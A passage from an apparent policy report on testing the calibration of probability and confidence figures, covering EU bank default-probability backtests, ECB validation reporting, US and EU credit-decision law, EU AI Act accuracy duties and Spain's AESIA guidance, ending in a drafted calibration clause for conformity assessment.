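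Reported probabilities of default (PDs) are usually too high. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) covers loans to small and medium-sized companies by 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. The average PD was about 1.5 times the default rate. Global Credit Data (2026), an association through which banks pool their loan records, reports a much wider gap for lower-rated borrowers in one of its datasets, with PDs near 3% and a default rate of around 0.4%.

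A PD of 3% for borrowers who default 0.4% of the time is badly calibrated by the definition in the first section. A supervisor can accept that because the error leaves the bank with more capital than it needs. But the same error may lead the bank to charge a borrower a higher interest rate or refuse the loan.

### Testing one grade

Article 185 of the regulation requires banks to regularly compare default rates with estimated probabilities of default in every grade. If a default rate falls outside the expected range, the bank must analyse why. The article, as quoted by the EBA, also requires banks to raise their estimates if defaults keep exceeding expectations.

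The simplest way to set the expected range is a binomial test. It starts by assuming that the PD is right and that borrowers default independently, and then gives the chance of seeing at least as many defaults as actually occurred. If that chance is below an agreed level, often 5%, the grade fails. For large grades, the highest default rate that passes is approximately

PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) ÷ number of borrowers).

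The table compares two grades, one with 1,000 borrowers and one with 100. Both have a PD of 2% and an actual default rate of 3%.

| | 1,000 borrowers, 30 defaults | 100 borrowers, 3 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least this many defaults if the PD is right | 2% | 32% |
| Defaults needed to fail the grade | 28 | 5 |
| Chance of failing if the true PD is 4% | 98% | 37% |

The larger grade fails the test and the smaller one passes, but the pass is almost no evidence that the smaller grade's reported PD is accurate, because the grade would probably have passed even if its true PD had been twice as high. An auditor who reads "no significant miscalibration" in a provider's report should therefore check how many cases the finding is based on.

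Very large grades have the opposite problem, because even a small error can make them fail. Casellina and colleagues describe a grade with 9,493 borrowers, a PD of 1.54% and 166 defaults (1.75%). The formula puts the limit at 165.9 defaults, so the grade failed by a single default, and about €29 billion of lending counted as miscalibrated. A pass or fail result doesn't show how large the error is, which an auditor also needs to know.

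### What banks send to the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its 2024 *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* require these banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty credit risk. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) explain the tests for credit models. For each rating grade, the bank reports the probability of default (PD) at the start of the year, the number of customers, how many of them defaulted and the result of a Jeffreys test.

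The Jeffreys test is closely related to the binomial test. It starts with a standard assumption about which default rates are plausible and updates it with the year's defaults. With N customers and D defaults, the result is a beta distribution for the true default rate, with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The bank reports the share of this distribution that lies below its PD. A small share means the true rate is probably higher than the PD.

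With a PD of 2%, the share is 1.6% for 30 defaults among 1,000 customers and 22% for 3 defaults among 100. These figures lead to the same conclusions as the binomial test, and Casellina and colleagues found that the two tests generally agree, particularly in large grades. Because banks report both the share and the underlying counts, the ECB can distinguish a narrow failure from a serious one.

The ECB's reporting also covers several problems from earlier sections:

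- **Separation.** The ECB also collects the model's AUROC and compares it with the figure from when the bank developed the model.
- **Missing cases.** Banks leave customers with out-of-date ratings out of the test, but they must report how many there were, what PDs they had and how many defaulted. This serves the same purpose as counting the patients who got no result from IDx-DR.
- **Human changes.** Ratings that staff have adjusted by hand stay in the test, and the bank reports how many there are. The test therefore covers the whole process that produces a PD, including the people.

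The PD in the test already includes the margin of conservatism, so a model can pass either because it is accurate or because the margin was large enough to hide its error. The Jeffreys test is also one-sided, so a PD cannot fail for being too high. The test would not detect a lender that exaggerated the risk of applicants it wanted to avoid, as in the scenario above. An auditor looking for that kind of abuse would need a two-sided version.

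### Why defaults in the same year are weaker evidence than they look

Both tests assume that borrowers default independently, but a recession or the closure of a large local employer can cause many of them to default together. A thousand borrowers who share an economy therefore give less information about the true probability of default than a thousand independent cases would.

Casellina and colleagues use a standard model of this effect. Each borrower has a creditworthiness z and defaults if it falls below a fixed level:

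z = √ρ × y + √(1 − ρ) × u.

Here y is the state of the economy, which is the same for all borrowers, and u is the borrower's own luck. The asset correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters. If ρ is zero, defaults are independent and the binomial test is correct. A grade with 1,000 borrowers and a true PD of 2% will then have 30 or more defaults about 2% of the time. If ρ is 5%, this will happen about 18% of the time, so the 30 defaults that made the grade above fail the test would be unremarkable.

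The researchers simulated the binomial test on well-calibrated models, of which it should have failed 5%. With a default probability of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, it failed 27% of grades with 1,000 borrowers and 37% of grades with 10,000. The test did worse with more borrowers because their individual luck averaged out and the test allowed less room for chance, but the effect of the economy stayed the same size.

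Bad years also tend to follow bad years. Casellina and colleagues add this persistence to the model and calculate new limits. For a grade of 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, the highest expected default rate is 7.5% if defaults are independent. It rises to 10% with an asset correlation of 5%, and to 13.5% with persistence of 80% as well.

The assumptions strongly affect how well European banks appear to do. The first three rows below cover all the lending in the study from 2017 to 2024, and the last covers 2024 alone.

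| Test | Share of lending in grades that fail |
|---|---|
| Binomial test, independent defaults | 16.7% |
| Corrected for 5% correlation and 40% persistence | 5.5% |
| Corrected for 5% correlation and 80% persistence | 3.5% |
| Second-highest default rate in the whole period, 5% correlation | 16.1% |

The researchers treat 3.5% as more realistic than 16.7%, but eight years of data are too few to confirm this. Their data suggest persistence of about 40%, while the 80% figure comes from earlier literature. They also say they chose a version of the model that makes very high default rates more common, to show how strict the binomial test is. The corrected figures are best read as the lenient end of a range.

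A lenient test can miss understated PDs. With an asset correlation of 10% and persistence of 80%, the limit for the grade with a PD of 5% rises to 17%, so a grade whose true PD was 10%, double the reported figure, would pass in most years.

Results from several years help with this. One bank in the study failed the binomial test on more than half of its lending in every year from 2018 to 2024. Persistence makes a run of failures more likely, but seven in a row are still a much better reason to investigate than one. The test in the last row of the table fails a grade if the grade's second-highest annual default rate over the period is too high, so one exceptional year cannot decide the outcome. But it does not allow for persistence, and at 40% persistence it would fail about 11% of well-calibrated grades instead of 5%.

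To measure how much the errors matter, Casellina and colleagues also raised the probability of default for every failing grade to the lowest level that would pass, then recalculated the banks' main capital ratio. The average ratio, originally 15.7%, fell by 0.10 percentage points under the binomial test and by 0.04 under the corrected one. For one bank, though, the average fall under the binomial test was about 1.4 points. There is no comparable formula for converting calibration errors in medical devices or chatbots into their consequences.

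The same problem affects AI systems outside banking. A software update or a new scanner can cause a diagnostic program to make the same mistake about hundreds of patients. An auditor who treats those mistakes as independent will overestimate how precisely the test measured calibration.

### Model guidance in the United States

American supervisors have relied on broader guidance. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It advised banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. It covered all kinds of models and set no limit on calibration error.

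On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 OCC bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

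The new guidance covers AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large bank that scores applicants with a conventional machine-learning model can follow the guidance to validate it. If the bank instead uses a language model to read the application and state a confidence, the guidance does not apply, even though stated confidence is the kind of report that most needs checking. Examiners can still object to unsafe practices under their general powers, but they and the bank have no agreed account of what validation should involve.

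### What refused applicants learn in the United States

Two federal laws determine most of what Americans learn when a lender refuses them credit. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific reasons, such as high card balances or a short time in their current job. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Likewise, "our system was not confident enough" would probably not be an adequate reason. The lender would have to identify what in the application had lowered the confidence.

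The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score from a consumer report to disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the company that supplied the score and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant might learn that she scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850, but she would not learn how many people with that score default, or whether a lender's cut-off of 650 marks a real difference in risk.

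The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars applying the first of these laws to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders could not just tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused.

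The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several documents on refusals based on AI, which probably include the 2023 circular. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

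The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons despite the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted existing law. The official commentary on Regulation B, which the trade association CDIA quotes, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant might not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But lenders have lost a clear statement of how the bureau applies these rules to AI, and the bureau is less likely to enforce them.

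### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The score was a probability that she would meet her payment obligations. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, since the bank had refused the loan.

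The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies only a confidence report and leaves the final decision to someone else may still be responsible. The ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score, so it may not apply when a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among many.

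The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 dealt with what the company must then explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

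Neither ruling requires the company to tell the person how often its scores turn out to be right. In *SCHUFA*, the Court pointed to the duty to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. A regulator could use that duty to demand calibration evidence from a credit agency, but the duty does not oblige the agency to share it with the applicant. The EU AI Act adds duties because it treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

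### Who sees which evidence

It is tempting to conclude that supervisors see calibration evidence and borrowers see none. That is broadly true, but with two exceptions.

| Recipient | Estimate for one person | Reasons | Comparison with actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | No, only by grade | No | Yes |
| Readers of a bank's public risk reports | No | No | Yes, by range of PD |
| Refused applicant in the United States | Often a score | Yes | No |
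| Refused applicant in the EU | Score, on request | On request, if the decision was automated | No |

The first exception is in the second row. Casellina and colleagues point out that EU banks with internal models already publish a table comparing probabilities of default (PDs) with default rates for each class of lending. Anyone can read the table, but a borrower who does not know her own PD cannot tell which figures apply to her. The researchers would like supervisors to publish a simple summary of test results across banks, but acknowledge that non-experts might misinterpret it.

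Second, supervisors do not see every model either. The ECB's reports cover models that banks use to calculate capital. Credit agencies such as SCHUFA are not banks, and many smaller lenders use fixed regulatory percentages instead of their own estimates of default probability. Lenders can therefore use a score to decide whether thousands of people get loans without any banking supervisor receiving a test of its calibration.

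Applicants might not gain much from a margin of error. Knowing the reasons for a decision lets an applicant correct a mistake in her file or pay down a card, but she can't act on "640, plus or minus 20." The default rate at her score might be more useful. If she learned that 94 out of 100 borrowers with her score had repaid, she could judge whether a high interest rate was fair, or look for a lender that accepts that level of risk. The rate would still describe a group, and it would leave out people whom lenders had refused. Lenders with enough past loans at each score could calculate it at little expense.

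### What a general-purpose model lacks

Supervisors can test probabilities of default (PDs) because a default is a recorded event with a legal definition, broadly a payment more than 90 days late or a borrower who is unlikely to pay. The bank knows within a year whether a default has happened. Some language model tasks have nearly as clear an outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others, such as summarising a contract or advising on a dispute, may never have an agreed right answer.

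Banks also have many similar cases. The grades that Casellina and colleagues studied had 3,670 borrowers on average, although one in twenty had 34 or fewer. A general-purpose model receives questions on every subject, and no one has sorted them into grades. Grouping the questions by stated confidence does not solve the problem, because a model's 90% can be reliable in chemistry and far too high in tax law. Kim and Kang found that the wording of the prompt also changes the stated confidence, so two customers with the same question may get different figures.

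Supervisory access is partly a matter of law, and legislators could extend it to AI companies. Banks accept it because they need permission to use their own models, and a supervisor can withdraw that permission. But access would be less useful for general-purpose models. A bank estimates the probability of default and later learns whether the borrower repaid. With a language model, the developer has the confidence report but only the customer may find out whether the answer was right, so a supervisor would need records from both the developer and the customer.

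The Capital Requirements Regulation calls for at least five years of data, but AI companies often replace a model within months. Even a long record of the old model's confidence reports is weak evidence of how reliable the new model's will be.

These gaps are much smaller for a company that uses a general-purpose model for one repeated task. The bank that sorts customers' messages with Jev has a fixed set of categories, thousands of similar cases and staff who can check a sample of the answers. It could report the number of cases and errors at each level of confidence, much as banks do for each grade of borrower. It would have to collect new results whenever the developer changed the model.

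## What the EU AI Act and its standards ask about confidence

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers AI in lending, medicine and many other fields, but its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, selecting job applicants and marking exams. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under certain older EU safety laws. Most diagnostic software qualifies this way.

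Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For the wrist software, the maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The Act's main provisions on accuracy, instructions and human oversight allow a system to report its confidence but do not require it to. They also do not require a provider to test whether reported confidence is calibrated, but some of their general duties affect a provider that chooses to show confidence reports.

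| Provision | What the provider must do | Confidence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Give deployers instructions for interpreting and using the output | Unmentioned, but the instructions should explain any score the system shows |
| Article 14 | Enable staff to oversee the system and resist over-reliance | Unmentioned, but permitted as an aid |
| Article 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Unmentioned, but a provider may declare calibration results |
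| Annex IV | Document tests, measures and accuracy for specific groups | Unmentioned, but a provider may include calibration results |

### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must state the level of accuracy a deployer can expect and the metrics used to measure it. Where applicable, they must also help the deployer interpret the output.

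A doctor who sees "no fracture, 90%" can't interpret the figure without knowing whether it is a tested probability or only a score for ranking images. There is a good case that the instructions must say which. The maker could comply by calling the figure a relative score, without comparing it with results. But if the instructions say that 90% means a nine-in-ten chance of no fracture, the claim must be correct, and the maker would need calibration results to support it.

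The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. How much the instructions reveal depends on which accuracy measure the provider has chosen. In the Disease X example, positive results were much less reliable in the hospital where the disease was rarer, although sensitivity and specificity were the same. A provider that declares how often positive results are right should therefore warn hospitals about disease rates, but one that declares only sensitivity and specificity could argue that it has nothing to warn about.

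### Human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who supervise it in use to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider considerable discretion.

Confidence reports could help human supervisors, since a low figure shows them where to look more closely. But a provider can't assume that showing the figure is enough, because radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when the AI gave them an uncertain probability. An inflated figure is probably more harmful. If a system reports 95% confidence in outputs that are right 70% of the time, an authority could reasonably argue that the design encourages the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

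### Accuracy as doing the intended task

Article 15 requires a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider must declare that level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions, but the article does not specify which metrics to use or set a minimum level (European Commission, *Article 15*).

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of outputs that are right, but the legal meaning is broader. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request to the European standards organisations, which defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task its designers intended. In the request, the Commission also warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. According to the Act's explanatory introduction, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's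 intended purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*).

Whether calibration is part of accuracy may therefore depend on how the provider describes the system's purpose. If a credit model is meant to estimate each applicant's probability of default, it does its task badly when its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. If it is meant only to rank applicants, it could do so perfectly with the same probabilities. The provider writes the description, so it has some control over whether calibration counts. An authority could respond by looking at what the system displays, because a provider that shows lenders a percentage will find it hard to argue that only the ranking matters.

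The duty to perform consistently has a similar weakness. A provider that declared only AUROC could report steady performance while its system's calibration got worse, as happened with EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model.

### Four choices behind "appropriate"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system is accurate enough requires value judgments. They identify four choices that involve such judgments, using software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as their example.

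The provider must first choose its measures. The researchers cite an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time. If it gave every answer 99.8% confidence, it would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would still miss every melanoma. Adding calibration to the declared measures is therefore useful only if the provider also reports how well the system finds rare cases.

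Next, the provider has to decide how to weigh the measures against each other. A common way to combine them is the F-score, which is calculated from precision (P), the share of positive results that are right, and recall (R), another name for sensitivity:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R).

The number β sets how much recall counts in the score. With β at 1, a program with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. But the first program misses 40% of melanomas and the second misses 10%, which is a large difference for patients. With β at 2, their scores become 0.64 and 0.82. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of β is not proportional, so an outsider would struggle to infer the provider's priorities from the score. They suggest that separate figures are easier to examine. Separate figures are also easier to examine than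 the Brier score, which combines calibration with separation.

The third choice concerns the reference dataset. Developers often divide their data so that each part contains the same mix of patients, but this gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. Two sexes, four skin types, four age bands and two diagnoses give 64 combinations. To check calibration in each combination at ten levels of confidence, a tester would need enough cases for 640 groups. A provider will have to leave out or merge some groups, and errors affecting people in those groups may go unnoticed.

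Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also recommend measuring uncertainty from two sources. The first is the limited test data. Developers usually assess this by bootstrapping, in which they draw many alternative test sets from the same data and see how much the result varies. The second is the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. For this the researchers suggest conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set or range meant to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A provider that measured both would have much of the evidence an auditor of confidence reports needs.

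Finally, someone has to decide how well a system must perform. The researchers say the melanoma software should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces a dermatologist's yearly examination. A lower level may be enough if the software only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that prescribed measures or uniform limits cannot work across all high-risk uses. The lender experiments support this conclusion for calibration, since no single limit on the expected calibration error suited all five tasks. This is a weaker objection to a duty to publish calibration results without a fixed limit.

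### Technical documentation

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The documentation is for the authorities and, where one is involved, the notified body, while deployers receive only the instructions for use.

The provider has to list its measures of accuracy and explain why they suit the system. This explanation probably gives a regulator the best chance to raise questions about confidence. If a product displays probabilities and the documentation reports only AUROC, the regulator can ask why a measure that ignores the size of the probabilities is appropriate. The documentation must also include test logs and signed test reports, which Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), treats as the main evidence of accuracy.

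Point 3 of the annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to document the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. These figures can reveal unequal accuracy, but not necessarily unequal calibration. Suppose the wrist software is right for 85% of children under six and 85% of older children, but its average confidence is 95% for the younger group and 85% for the older one. The accuracy figures are equal, but doctors will trust the software too much when they treat the younger children.

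A provider needs sensitive personal data to make such comparisons by ethnicity or health. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the Act, lets providers and deployers use this data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Checking calibration by group seems to fit that purpose. However, the article forbids giving other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor would probably have to rely on results that the provider calculates. The cryptographic proofs in the lender scenario are meant to solve this problem.

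### Confidence from someone else's model

A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model is the tool's provider, but it may know little about the model. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs to comply with the Act. Member states must make violations subject to fines.

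The hiring company could use these negotiations to ask for token probabilities or calibration results. The article mentions neither, so whether it gets them will depend on what the tool's provider can show it needs and how much bargaining power that provider has. Some developers already withhold token probabilities from outside testers and would probably resist such requests.

Article 25 also makes a customer the provider if they adapt an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider then has to cooperate, which includes, where relevant, disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. A developer that knows its model is overconfident about legal questions should therefore tell a customer who turns it into a high-risk legal tool. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk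 one.

### Who checks

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider assesses its own system through internal control, without a notified body (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). These points cover every listed use except biometrics, such as remote facial identification, which may require a notified body. Credit scoring is in point 5, so the company that sells a credit model chooses the measures, runs the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has passed.

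Outside scrutiny of a credit model comes after it is on the market, when national market surveillance authorities can examine the documentation and act against a provider that has broken the rules. According to the law firm Cooley, financial supervisors remain the main enforcers for banks and other financial institutions. This helps because they already have experience comparing probabilities of default with actual defaults. The Act also covers credit scores that banks do not use to calculate capital, which the European Central Bank's validation reports leave out.

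Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation when they need it for their work. They go through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the provider or deployer. A body investigating the lender that labelled unwanted applicants "uncertain" could ask for the lender's test records. But if the lender had never measured calibration, the records would not show whether those labels reflected real uncertainty.

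A notified body usually assesses diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the notified body has to judge whether the maker has shown appropriate accuracy. It could ask for calibration results if the device displays a probability, but the Act does not require it to.

The 2026 amendments let notified bodies for medical devices start assessing the AI requirements under their existing status, if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendments taking effect (by late January 2028).

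### New dates and the effect on medical devices

The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Parliament and the Council postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They did so mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

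Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

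It isn't clear whether recalibrating an old system would count as a significant change. Rescaling a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks applicants, which suggests recalibration wouldn't count. But it can change who gets a loan if the lender uses a fixed cut-off. A cautious provider might leave inaccurate probabilities alone to avoid a full conformity assessment, so guidance would be useful.

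Lawmakers removed machinery, but not medical devices, from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. To reduce overlap, they also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific duties for a product if the law on that product gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt these measures by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start to apply to devices.

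The affected duties could include those in Articles 13 to 15 and the documentation required by Annex IV. Device makers can argue that they already have to state the limits of their devices' accuracy and describe performance in the instructions. They would find it harder to point to a clear equivalent in the device rules of the duty to explain why a measure of accuracy is appropriate. If the Commission limited that duty, a notified body would lose one of its better grounds for asking about calibration.

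### Standards that are ready and standards that are not

Since the Act leaves "appropriate accuracy" open, much of the detail should come from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers do not have to follow them, but if they do, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

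In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, including its testing procedures. A provider can follow sound procedures and still choose measures that leave out calibration, so an auditor can learn little from compliance with EN 18286 about whether a system's confidence reports are reliable.

A separate document, prEN 18229-4, covers accuracy. The letters "pr" mark it as a draft, and following a draft gives a provider no presumption of compliance. The older sources refer to a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected that draft to explain how to select, measure and document accuracy. They expected it to leave the hard choices to providers and ultimately to the authorities, because standards organisations usually avoid contested value judgments and experts do not agree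 on acceptable error rates across so many fields.

Another draft, prEN 18281, covers computer vision and is more relevant to software that reads X-rays or photographs. Its choice of measures will matter because providers tend to test what a standard lists. If the final version listed only measures such as precision and recall, a provider could follow it without comparing the confidence percentages its software displays with actual results.

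The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. A joint standard for medical devices would be well suited to explaining how manufacturers should test the probabilities their devices display.

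If standards end up determining which errors matter, how organisations write them is important too. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a request about how AI standards are written. A hospital or a borrowers' association has a strong interest in whether a standard includes calibration, but may lack the staff to follow years of technical drafting.

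### Spain's guide

While the accuracy standard is unfinished, AESIA's December 2025 guide gives more direct advice on confidence. The guide came from a Spanish pilot in which companies worked on compliance with the help of experts and authorities. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendments.

AESIA observes that an uncalibrated model's outputs do not always come with a reliable level of confidence. It says that providers must document a model's uncertainty, which it defines as confidence in the model's results, and that outputs should ideally come with a measure of uncertainty. The word "must" goes further than the Act, which never mentions the subject. A Spanish provider that ignored the advice would not automatically break the law, but it could expect questions from the agency.

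The guide also says providers should give a system a way to alert a person when it needs supervision because it cannot guarantee the minimum accuracy in its documentation. AESIA recommends training the people who receive these alerts to interpret the accuracy measures and the uncertainty attached to them.

AESIA's guide is less helpful on how to check a confidence report. Its main list of measures for classification includes precision, recall, the F-score and AUROC, but not calibration error. Calibration appears only in a separate list of ways to define fairness between groups. A provider could therefore document a confidence figure for every output and use only measures from the main list, without finding out whether the figures are right.

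One of AESIA's own examples has this problem. An imaginary system estimates the probability that a report to the police is false, and its provider selects AUROC as a measure of accuracy. If all the system's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, its AUROC would be the same, but an officer who saw 60% instead of 30% might well treat the person who made the report differently.

In another example, a system combines several models to recommend employees for promotion, and the provider bases the confidence figure on how closely the models agree. This detects cases where the models disagree, but it has the same weakness as asking a language model the same question repeatedly. If all the models learned from past decisions that undervalued part-time staff, they could agree on the wrong candidate and report high confidence. To find that error, the provider would have to compare the recommendations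 with evidence of how well employees performed.

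## A calibration requirement for conformity assessment, drafted and tested

AESIA tells providers to document a model's confidence but gives them little help checking it. Lawmakers or a standards body could fill that gap by adding a calibration clause to the conformity assessment rules. The clause below is an illustration, not existing or proposed law. Working through its details shows what such a duty would cost and where it could fail.

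### What existing frameworks offer

Frameworks outside the AI Act contain useful parts but no ready-made rule. The best-known American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. Its chapter on trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a realistic test set, and leaves the choice of measures and limits to human judgment. The accompanying playbook, *Measure*, suggests that organisations set acceptable limits for performance, document variation with methods such as confidence intervals, warn users when outputs may be unreliable, and record which measures they considered but did not use. An auditor could then find a provider's decision not to test calibration in the file.

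NIST is revising the framework, and its latest drafts give no sign of a uniform test. In August 2026 it published a method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft templates for public documents about AI systems, which NIST had released a month earlier. A table of calibration results would fit easily into such a template.

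The international standards organisations ISO and IEC specify how to test classifiers in *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). Its table of contents lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F-score and AUROC, but not calibration error or the Brier score. The document is more useful on how to run a test, and prohibits, for example, any overlap between test and training data. A draft replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will cover more kinds of system.

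The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of desirable properties on the European Defence Agency's website, includes "uncertainty calibration" as one of five things to evaluate under reliability. It gives no method for measuring calibration and no limit on miscalibration. The working group took the five from the article "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability".

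The closest thing to a working rule is *ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025), a reporting guideline for researchers who use language models in health economics, from a working group of the professional society ISPOR. One of its ten domains is calibration and uncertainty. Researchers should report whether and how they assessed uncertainty and whether the model's confidence seemed well calibrated, or explain why the domain does not apply. The working group rates the maturity of measurement in this domain as low and notes that nobody has validated the expected calibration error (ECE) for the field's own tasks. This is a good reason to be cautious about setting a fixed limit on ECE, but a weaker reason not to report results.

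### A draft clause

1. The provider shall state what event each confidence figure refers to and how the system produces the figure.
2. The provider shall test the figures on new cases that represent the system's intended use, and on groups of people chosen by an independent body.
3. For each confidence level and each group, the provider shall report the number of cases, the average confidence, and the share of outputs that were right, with a 95% interval. It shall also report separation and the share of cases in which the system abstained.
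4. The provider shall set a tolerance for each confidence level that reflects the harm an error would cause. Over all cases, the interval shall not extend below the reported confidence by more than the tolerance. If a group's interval lies wholly below the reported confidence, the provider shall correct the figure for that group or warn users.
5. The independent body shall hold the test cases and release them only after the provider has fixed the version it will test.
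6. The provider shall repeat the test at least once a year, and after any change to the system or its users that could affect the figures.

Part 4 covers only overconfidence, which is the usual danger in diagnosis. The clause would need a matching limit on underconfidence for a lender that could exaggerate its doubts about some applicants.

### The event and the cases

"No fracture, 90%" could mean that a panel of radiologists would agree with the software on nine in ten such images, or that nine in ten such children would still show no fracture at a second examination two weeks later. The two rates will differ because some fractures do not show on the first X-ray. Part 1 requires the provider to choose one meaning, and that choice determines which records count as right answers. For a language model, the description must include the exact prompt, because its wording affects the confidence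 figure.

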